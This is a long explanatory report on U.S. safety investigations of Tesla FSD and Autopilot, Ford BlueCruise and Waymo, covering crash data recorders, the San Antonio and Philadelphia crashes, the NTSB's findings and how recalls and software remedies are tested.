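Tesla's answers would support a defect finding if its records showed that misses had risen in dangerous conditions and that it had released the change anyway. They would help Tesla if misses had stayed level or fallen, or if it had added another protection, such as automatically reducing speed. NHTSA asked for the trade-offs Tesla observed. If Tesla never measured them, it can't show that the changes were safe.

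### "Regressions" and the removal of radar

Tesla's internal documents often use the word "regressions" when they discuss performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in one version and fails in the next. NHTSA asked Tesla for its own definition, how it calculates the metric and whether either has changed.

The definition matters because the number of regressions depends on the baseline. If FSD has never recognised dust clouds, a new version that also fails to recognise them has not regressed, so Tesla could report no regressions while the weakness remains. Small losses can also build up unnoticed. If each release detected 1% fewer foggy scenes than the last and Tesla's test allowed a loss of that size, ten releases would reduce detection by almost 10% and each would pass.

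The most useful baseline would be the last version that used radar. NHTSA asked for Tesla's validation in reduced visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. A clear loss of performance in fog would support a defect finding if the warning system wasn't good enough to make up for it. If the camera-only version performed at least as well as the radar version, ODI would have to base its case on the warnings alone.

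The document titled "Radar Saves Us" may contain such a comparison. NHTSA asked for the material behind it and an explanation of how it relates to any design change that affects the alleged defect. That explanation could matter more than the document itself, because an engineer's general preference for radar has little to do with the allegation, whereas a test in which cameras lost track of a vehicle in glare, followed by a decision about the warning system, would be central to it.

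Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss, though it acknowledges not knowing the contents. It also reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar. In private messages to Electrek's editor, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time.

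Electrek's guess about the document's contents is plausible, but even if correct, it wouldn't prove that the cars are defective. Almost any car would be safer with an extra sensor, and the law prohibits unreasonable risk, not every risk that better equipment could reduce. The document would support a defect finding if it showed that Tesla knew of a specific danger in glare or fog and that neither the cameras nor the warnings dealt with it. It would be much weaker evidence if it described the benefits of radar in an unrelated situation, or a danger that Tesla later removed.

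### What NHTSA did not ask for

The mileage request in NHTSA's 2026 letter doesn't separate out driving in reduced visibility, so the answer can't establish the crash rate in those conditions. The request also starts from July 2024, whereas in November 2024 NHTSA asked for mileage from January 2016. The answer to the 2026 letter therefore won't, by itself, give mileage for the months around the fatal crash.

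ODI didn't specifically request near misses in the letter either, although recordings of drivers who braked in time could show far more about response times than nine crashes can. ODI did request every test and analysis related to the alleged defect, so it might still receive some of this material, but only if Tesla has studied it.

In 2024, NHTSA also asked Tesla for its overall assessment of the alleged defect, including its causes and the safety risk. It did not repeat that question in 2026, although the definition of the defect had changed. NHTSA may have decided that measurements would be more useful than having Tesla restate its position. It can still follow up, as it did during the preliminary evaluation, when it sent at least one further information request and later emailed Tesla about it.

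### What redaction conceals

The public can read almost all of NHTSA's questions but few of Tesla's answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. On 9 March 2026, nine days before the upgrade, Tesla requested confidential treatment for data on eight crash reports. NHTSA had asked about those reports six days earlier.

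Outside engineers therefore can't check the detection distances, the error counts, the thresholds or the time between the last alert and each crash. If ODI closes the case without action, they may not be able to tell whether Tesla's detector performed well or ODI lacked the evidence to prove that it didn't.

Some secrecy is reasonable, for example about what Tesla's training data contains. In its 2024 request, Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that protects commercial information if a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The case is weaker for alert timing, because any owner can measure it with a phone camera. NHTSA could publish alert times and miss rates for each condition without revealing how the software works.

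### Tests on vehicles

Tesla's records can show how FSD performed in Tesla's tests, but ODI can also test the cars. NHTSA says ODI will evaluate FSD's performance in degraded roadway conditions but doesn't describe how. According to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, the upgrade means investigators will expand their testing of existing vehicles and systems.

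Investigators could run a useful and fairly simple test with a soft dummy car on a closed track. They would produce fog or dust with machines and measure visibility with an instrument that records how much light is lost over a known distance. For glare, they could drive towards a low sun. They would approach the dummy at several speeds with FSD engaged, while a camera filmed the screen and recorded any chime, and GPS equipment recorded the distance to the dummy. A test driver would brake at a preset point if FSD hadn't braked by then.

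In each run, investigators would record the distance at which the alert appeared, which they could compare with the distance a driver needs to react. They would also run the test in clear air, because a failure there would point to a different problem. Someone in the passenger seat could note when they first saw the dummy, because a missing alert is most dangerous when the driver can still see well and has no reason to suspect that the cameras are impaired.

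A few repeatable failures would be strong evidence. In the X-car case, the government lost partly because neither side could reproduce the alleged fault in tests on hundreds of cars. If FSD gave no timely alert in eight of ten approaches under the same glare, Tesla could no longer blame unusual circumstances or careless drivers.

Test runs can all succeed even when the failure rate is substantial. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With 30 runs, this is still 5% when $p$ is 9.5%, so 30 timely alerts would not rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. Investigators would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, and the result would apply only to the software version and conditions tested. Tesla can update the cars remotely, so ODI would have to record the version before every run and prevent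 updates during the programme.

ODI could run the same tests on other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. If they all failed to detect the same dust cloud, Tesla could argue that no one has solved the problem, though a danger common to every system can still be unreasonable. If a competitor's camera-based system warned the driver in time and FSD did not, ODI would have evidence that Tesla could feasibly provide a better warning without bringing back radar.

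## Finding the cause of a crash from vehicle data

Investigators use the car's recordings and evidence from the scene to reconstruct what an automated driving system did before a crash. Track tests can show how the system performs in fog or glare, but not what it did before a particular crash. Investigators need to know whether the sensors registered the hazard, whether the software recognised it, what the software planned to do about it, and what the driver was doing. They can't determine most of this from the wreck alone.

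### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals, steering and seat belts in the last seconds | What the sensors detected | The car's owner, though police can often read it |
| Internal network log | Messages between the car's computers, such as a request to brake | Why a computer did or didn't send a message | Manufacturer |
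| Stored detections | Which objects the software recognised, where, and how confidently | Objects it never recognised | Manufacturer |
| Planned path | Where the software intended to go, and how fast | Whether it had the right picture of the road | Manufacturer |
| Video | What was in view | How the software interpreted it | Manufacturer, or the owner of a dashcam |
| Software version | Which program and settings were running | How that version behaves | Manufacturer |
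| Scene measurements | Sight lines, lighting and the vehicles' positions | Anything that happened inside the software | Police and federal investigators |

Stored detections and planned paths are the most useful records for separating perception errors from planning errors. If the log lists a stopped truck 100 m ahead and the planned path runs through it, perception worked and planning failed. Perception failed if the log lists no truck but video shows one in plain view.

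Consumer cars store little of this data. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. It explains that a federal regulation governs event data recorders, but no rule requires a car to record data about its driver assistance system, so each manufacturer decides what to keep.

### The Tempe crash

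In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An event data recorder would have shown little more than that the car barely slowed down. Uber's system had also logged its detections, which the NTSB used to trace the failure in its 2019 report.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to limit false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, had been looking at a phone. Because the sensors had registered Herzberg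 in time, better sensors alone would not have fixed the problem.

### Replay and counterfactual simulation

Engineers replay a log by running the recorded sensor data through the driving software again. If the original version produces the same detections as it did before the crash, they can try a newer version or a different threshold and see what changes. They need the raw sensor data, the exact software version and accurate timestamps. A list of detections is not enough, because it leaves out whatever the software failed to detect.

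Replay becomes unreliable once the new software would have acted differently. If it brakes two seconds earlier, the car is no longer where the cameras recorded the later images. From then on, engineers need a counterfactual simulation, which calculates where the car would have gone and what its sensors would have measured. They must also assume how other people would have moved.

The Tempe investigation included both methods. Uber replayed the sensor data through revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Volvo simulated its own automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off when Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Nobody knows how she would have reacted to a car that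 slowed down, so the 20 variations are more convincing than a single run.

However, both companies were assessing their own products, as was Tesla when it estimated that an update might have affected three of the nine reduced-visibility crashes. An outside investigator needs the log and the software to check such a claim, and the manufacturer usually controls both.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

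At 9:48 pm, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, was engaged. The road was dry, straight and lit.

Police read the Ford's event data recorder. It showed a speed of 74.7 mph at impact, no braking and no evasive steering in the last five seconds. It also showed that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the car had not requested it.

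The NTSB removed two other modules, which only Ford could decode. One belonged to the driver-monitoring system and recorded where the driver was looking five times a second. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB gives his total time looking at the road as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another.

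Yet the same module had rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford's system alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, and glancing at the road for just 0.2 seconds resets the timer. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, but his brief glances prevented another. An investigator who relied on the "attentive" rating instead of the gaze data would have wrongly concluded that he was paying attention.

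The second module should have stored what the camera and radar detected, but it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the impact might have cut its power. The NTSB interprets the missing braking request as a sign that the system had not detected a hazard, and it lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. But automatic braking requires high confidence, and the surviving records don't show whether the system missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence to brake.

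The evidence about the driver is much stronger. He had a clear view of the Honda's position for 1,300 feet (about 400 m), or 12 seconds at his speed. With the 2.5-second delay and firm braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, he would have needed about 176 m to stop. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda, and the NTSB concluded from her account that her car had not been directly ahead of the Ford, hiding the Honda.

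### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another 2022 Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise engaged hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius, apparently to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

This time, the module that stored detections worked. It kept two seconds of data from before the crash:

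| Time before impact | Ford's speed | Vehicle ahead, according to the log | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | Moving, 4.65 m to the right | 71 m |
| 1.8 s | 71.0 mph | Moving, 5.05 m to the right | 71 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | None | None |
| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | Stationary | 15 m |
| 0.2 s | 72.0 mph | Stationary | 8 m |

The NTSB matched the moving vehicle in the first two rows with a Hyundai Genesis that had swerved around the stopped cars and left tyre marks. At 71 mph, the Ford was about 64 m from the Elantra two seconds before impact, so a vehicle 71 m ahead and well to the right was just beyond the Elantra, in the next lane. According to the log, the Ford was 7.3 seconds from reaching this vehicle, so the gap was closing at about 22 mph and the Genesis was travelling at roughly 49 mph.

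The Elantra first appears in the log 0.4 seconds before impact. Even if the Ford had immediately braked at 8 m/s², it would have slowed by only about 7 mph before the collision. Every row of the log also has a confidence value of 0, and automatic braking requires a 5. The Ford requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

When the log lists no vehicle, it still fills in "moving" as the default type, so a reader who looked only at the type column would think the Ford was following a moving car for most of the last two seconds. The module also stores data only on the vehicle directly ahead, using signals from the camera and from the camera and radar combined. It can't show whether the radar alone had picked up an echo from the Elantra that the software discarded.

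The images the module stored are too coarse for a useful replay. They measure 160 by 120 pixels, and the module saved only one per second. If the camera had a 50-degree field of view, the Elantra would have been about five pixels wide two seconds before impact.

The driver-monitoring record was also misleading. It showed with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road for the full five seconds, but a photograph from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in the same direction. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and said that cannabis might have worsened her impairment. According to Newsday, prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

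### Whether a slower car could have stopped

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have seen the Elantra's position from at least 524 feet (160 m) away. A vehicle covers that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. However, the Genesis may have blocked the view for part of that time, and two seconds of data is not enough to show when it changed lanes.

The table shows estimates of what an attentive driver could have done by braking alone, again assuming a 2.5-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². The second row covers the case where the Genesis hid the Elantra until the Ford was 95 m away, three seconds from impact at 71 mph.

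| Distance at which the driver sees the Elantra | At 71 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m | Hits it at about 15 mph | Stops after 84 m |
| 95 m | Hits it at about 64 mph | Stops after 84 m |

At 45 mph the driver can stop in both cases, but at 71 mph the outcome depends almost entirely on something the car didn't record. The conclusion that speed contributed to the crash is therefore much better supported than any claim about what an attentive driver could have done at 71 mph. Based on how the Mach-E performed in existing tests, the NTSB also concluded that Ford's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

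It is less clear why the car was travelling so fast under BlueCruise. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows speed limits but lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above them. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. If the camera had read a 45 mph sign, the maximum would have been 65 mph. None of the car's recorders stores the speed limit the car detected or whether this feature was on.

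### Why BlueCruise doesn't slow for some stopped vehicles

BlueCruise controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) says Ford designed this cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more. The NTSB says the cut-off applies above 65 mph. Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were travelling well above both speeds.

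Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The system responds to a car that brakes to a halt ahead, but not to one that was already parked in the lane when it came into range.

The log reports vehicles only within 150 m. This cut-off is meant to prevent false braking for signs and bridges, which the sensors are more likely to mistake for stopped vehicles at long range. A car that passes 200 signs and bridges an hour and mistakes one in 10,000 for a stopped vehicle would brake unnecessarily once every 50 hours on average, possibly with a truck close behind. Stopping comfortably, at 3 m/s², takes 128 m from 62 mph and 187 m from 75 mph. At 75 mph, the system would therefore have to brake harder or start braking before the log could list the stopped vehicle.

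Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, has no such cut-off for vehicles. But it activates only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving up to 80 mph, but above the cut-off at night, the driver may be the only protection against a stopped car. The owner's manual does not say that cruise control won't slow down for a stopped car at these speeds.

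The cut-off may not have caused the Philadelphia crash. The log lists no stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, so even without the cut-off, cruise control would have had nothing to respond to before then, unless the cut-off also affects what the log contains. The missing data from San Antonio make it impossible to tell whether the cut-off caused that crash.

### The NTSB's conclusions and recommendations

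In findings adopted on 31 March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who failed to respond and relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver failed to respond because of distraction, and the Philadelphia driver because of impairment and probably phone use. The contributing factors the NTSB listed for San Antonio were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. For Philadelphia, they were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise.

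The NTSB also found that Ford's collision warning and automatic braking probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. It added that FMVSS 127, a recent federal standard for automatic braking, covers such situations, which suggests that NHTSA thinks manufacturers can build systems that handle them.

It made six new recommendations:

- The Transportation Department should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do.
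- NHTSA should require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- NHTSA should require those cars to record the system's status, alerts and faults.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and recognises a phone held in front of the road.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should require automatic braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles, and set tighter speed tolerances.

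The recommendations on driver monitoring address the clearest failures in the evidence. Requiring automatic braking may prevent other crashes but would not have changed these two, because both drivers had left it on. The NTSB's request to Ford covers only new vehicles, so any change to cars already on the road would have to come from Ford voluntarily or through NHTSA's investigation.

The request for better records is part of a long dispute. The NTSB first asked for standard data on automated vehicle control in 2017, and it classed NHTSA's response to the new version of that request as unacceptable on the same day the NTSB issued the new version.

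### NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, when the driver posted on an owners' forum monitored by Ford staff, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The Philadelphia car had tried to place an automatic emergency call two seconds after impact, with a message that included the type of crash and the airbag deployment. But the data Ford routinely collected to evaluate BlueCruise did not include airbag deployment.

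Ford reported both crashes under the Standing General Order, and ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24012, on 25 April 2024. The evaluation covered an estimated 130,050 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2024). On 17 January 2025, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25001, and revised the estimate to 129,222 vehicles.

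By then NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. These cover 2,539,962 vehicles by Ford's count, not just the 129,222, because NHTSA had also asked about comparable Ford and Lincoln models. Most of those models have Lane Centering Assist, a hands-on system that uses the same kind of cruise control. Only four of the crashes in the case file involved a Mach-E with BlueCruise.

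| Calculation | Crashes per million vehicles |
|---|---|
| 4 Mach-E crashes ÷ 129,222 Mach-Es | 31 |
| 32 crashes ÷ 2,539,962 Ford and Lincoln vehicles | 13 |
| 32 crashes ÷ 129,222 Mach-Es (wrong) | 248 |

The last calculation is an easy mistake that makes the Mach-E look eight times worse. Even the first two are weak measures because they don't account for mileage.

Of the 32 crashes, NHTSA found only four besides the two fatal ones in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es and two involved models with Lane Centering Assist. The other reports may be more useful for understanding how the system behaves, because they include near misses that crash reports leave out. NHTSA found a trend of owners who said that cruise control had failed to react to a stopped or slow vehicle, often forcing them to brake hard, but it doesn't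 say how many of the 2,004 reports fit this description. Drivers who described the lack of braking as unexpected apparently didn't know about the limitation.

On 18 June 2025, ODI sent Ford 25 more requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect as the system's failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something in front of the car. That is broader than the allegation against Tesla, which concerns detecting poor visibility and warning the driver. ODI asked Ford to justify the speed cut-off and list the alternatives it considered. It also asked how darkness, closing speed and the other vehicle's lights affect performance, and what BlueCruise does when it detects a hazard it can't avoid.

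Ford's answers were due on 6 August 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have published them, closed the case or asked for a recall since then. In January 2026, EA25001 missed ODI's old goal of finishing within a year.

### When a crash lies outside a system's capability

The NTSB investigated why two particular crashes happened and concluded that the drivers weren't watching and the situation was probably beyond the technology. Those findings don't settle NHTSA's question, which is whether it is unreasonably dangerous to let people use Ford's BlueCruise at speeds where it won't slow down for a stopped car. NHTSA counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, and it opened the engineering analysis partly to evaluate drivers' ability to respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

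Ford says the driver must provide that response. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the company has repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention and judgment. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told regulators its safeguards worked as designed and most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. Ford also told the NTSB that the rest of the industry shares its concern about false detections.

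In The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford also says that BlueCruise is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention, and that it has enabled more than half a billion miles of safe travel. The mileage is substantial, but it proves little without a crash rate for similar cars driven manually on the same highways. Whether drivers pay attention is also the main point in dispute.

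Ford's argument is strongest for the Philadelphia crash. Driving drunk at 27 mph over the limit in a work zone is extreme misuse, and perhaps no reasonable warning would have reached the driver. The argument is weaker for the San Antonio crash. That driver showed no signs of intoxication, was going less than 5 mph over the limit, and was looking at a map on the car's own screen. Many owners will do that, so a court could treat it as foreseeable misuse. The safeguards worked as designed, but only a fifth of a second of attention was needed to reset the alert.

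Ford also had some warning. The Wall Street Journal reviewed confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that some drivers in Ford's research misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to alerts. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before launch and has found no sign of confusion among customers since. But owners told NHTSA that the lack of braking surprised them, which is evidence of confusion.

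This doesn't make the speed cut-off a defect, because removing it could cause more crashes than it prevents if cars began braking for bridges. Ford could instead limit hands-free driving to speeds at which cruise control responds to stopped vehicles. But a car doing 60 mph on a 75 mph highway would also be a hazard, and cruise control would still have to detect the stopped vehicle. Stricter driver monitoring has fewer drawbacks. It wouldn't improve detection, but it would make the driver more likely to be watching the road when the car fails to detect a vehicle.

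## Recalls, closures and tests of software remedies

ODI's investigations of Tesla's FSD and Ford's BlueCruise appear to still be open. Each can end with ODI closing it without finding a defect, the manufacturer recalling the vehicles, or NHTSA ordering a recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court. Contested orders are rare, and NHTSA's defeat in the X-car case is one reason it might prefer to negotiate.

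Closing an investigation without a finding doesn't rule out a defect. For example, ODI identified no defect in Autopilot after the fatal Williston crash in 2016. In a similar fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. ODI reviewed that crash in a later investigation of Autopilot, which ended in a recall.

### Autopilot and the parked emergency vehicles

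The later investigation began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at emergency scenes and covered about 765,000 vehicles, according to Digital Trends. ODI upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022, by which time it included 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot stopped controlling the vehicle less than a second before impact on average, so a driver who relied on it until then had no time to react.

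ODI then reviewed 956 crashes, reported through August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It examined 446 in detail, using video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, though it had video and logs for some. The table gives the counts from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
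| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

Investigators used the first three groups, 467 crashes in all, as the evidence for a defect. They could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed review. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight.

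At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 m in five seconds. In that distance, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react could change lanes or brake almost to a stop. The 59 crashes with at least five seconds of visibility are therefore strong evidence that drivers weren't watching, and the other 50 are weaker evidence. ODI wrote in its closing résumé, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024), that attentive drivers had time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal crashes. But ODI had measured the time in only about half of them, and a driver with less than two seconds may be able to do little more to mitigate a crash than touch the brake before impact.

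The drivers' reactions support ODI's main point, though. In 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

ODI based its case on a comparison of Autopilot with other systems rather than on a crash rate, partly because of the reporting gaps described earlier. Tesla's cars mostly send crash data when an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its steering when they succeeded, whereas the other systems ODI tested let the driver steer and then resumed. ODI concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on attention with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it.

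The alleged defect therefore concerned driver supervision. The driver's attention mattered because Autopilot failed to respond to a parked fire engine, but the recall was not meant to fix that failure.

### Recall 23V-838 and the query into its remedy

Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles, on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. NHTSA says its analysis aligns with Tesla's conclusion in the filing. Digital Trends, however, reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars anyway, so no court had to resolve the disagreement.

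The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an optional setting that engages Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two, and makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
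- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

On 25 April 2024, ODI closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether this remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons: crashes in cars with the remedy, the agency's tests, an opt-in feature that drivers could reverse, and related updates that Tesla had left out of the recall.

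ODI had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), nine were frontal (45%), six involved lost traction (30%) and five followed an accidental override (25%). This is almost exactly the mix before the recall, but it doesn't show whether the remedy reduced crashes, because halving all three types would have left the mix unchanged.

The monthly counts suggest the opposite. ODI had found 216 crashes of these types in about a year of reports before the recall, or roughly 17 a month, compared with 20 in the four and a half months after it, or roughly four a month. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the remedy prevented about three-quarters of the crashes. However, the later count was preliminary, many cars received the update partway through the period, and some reports had probably not arrived. Neither comparison is very informative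 without mileage data.

With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's Ohio test centre found no difference in when the attention warnings began before and after the update. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Philip Koopman took NHTSA's letter as a sign that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was meant to pacify the agency. The test supports his view for cars with a covered camera, but not necessarily for other cars.

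The optional setting is easier to criticise because it was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. The drivers most likely to turn it on are probably the careful ones who are least likely to need it.

NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what a proper evaluation requires, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy and any prediction of how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire first response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a decision, and a Digital Trends timeline from October 2026, two and a half years after the query opened, lists no closure.

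### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's case was smaller and quicker. ODI opened preliminary evaluation PE24016 on 13 May 2024. It covered an estimated 444 vehicles and 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). The driverless cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and some had driven in the opposing lane or into construction zones.

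Ten days later ODI knew of nine more incidents. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), ODI expressed concern that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A chain that a person can see may still be hard for software to detect, because it is thin and so returns few laser points and fills few pixels. ODI asked for video of each incident along with the path the software had planned, which investigators need to tell a perception error from a planning error.

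The public record doesn't show whether the problem was in detecting the objects or in responding to them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the object, and gives no more specific cause. The report lists seven collisions with gates or chains that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo told the agency about later. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

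Waymo says it was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It released new software on 7 November 2024 and had it on every affected car by 26 December. It filed the recall, which covered 1,212 driving systems, on 12 May 2025. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions but gives no figure. The last collision it lists happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't say which software that car was running.

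NHTSA closed the evaluation on 25 July 2025 without an engineering analysis, citing two Waymo recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One of the recalls followed a collision with a utility pole. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives the final count as 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Those figures cover all the behaviour under investigation, not only incidents involving gates and chains.

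Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA closes Waymo investigation*, a law firm's advice to the industry, treats the outcome as a reward for a rapid response and open communication. Crash severity must have mattered too, since the frontal Autopilot crashes killed 14 people. Waymo's remedy was also easier to carry out because the company owned every affected car and had no drivers whose habits needed to change.

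### Why delivery is not proof

Tesla had delivered its remedy, a software update, to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (98.8%), according to its latest count in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Replacing a rusting fuel tank is good evidence that the danger has gone, because the old tank is no longer in the car. But a software update replaces one imperfect detector or warning with another, so someone still has to measure how often the new one fails.

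Engineers can begin by replaying recordings of the original crashes through the new software. The remedy has failed if the software still misses an obstacle, but detecting it is weaker evidence of success, because the engineers probably used the same recordings to develop the fix. Software that detects the obstacles in all 16 of Waymo's collisions could have learned to recognise only those 16.

A better test uses gates and chains that the developers have never used, at other sites, at dusk and in rain. Testers should divide the recordings by site so that images of the same gate can't appear in both the development and test sets. WoodScape had a similar problem with consecutive frames. As with the track tests, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

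The new software must also avoid braking for things that only look like a chain. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software after sudden, unexpected braking led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA counted four crashes, three with injuries, among 258 vehicles. Unexpected braking injured more people in that small fleet than collisions with gates and chains did in Waymo's.

Updates can also break something that used to work. To check for this, testers run both versions on a large, fixed set of scenes and count how many the update fixes and how many it breaks. Suppose that out of 10,000 scenes, the new version corrects 60 and fails in 40 that the old one handled. It has 20 fewer failures overall, but the company shouldn't release it if the 60 involve gates and the 40 involve pedestrians.

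A company can restrict where its cars drive until it has a tested remedy. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems that could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while the software fix was still in development. Investigators can verify that restriction from trip records without measuring a detector's error rate.

### Comparing crash rates before and after

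Good test results don't show whether crashes on the road will fall. To find out, investigators need to compare similar driving before and after the update. Suppose an update for sun glare arrives in March, and glare crashes drop from 12 in winter to four in spring. If the cars drove 6 million miles in glare during the winter and 2 million in the spring, the crash rate was two per million miles in both seasons, and there is no sign that the update helped.

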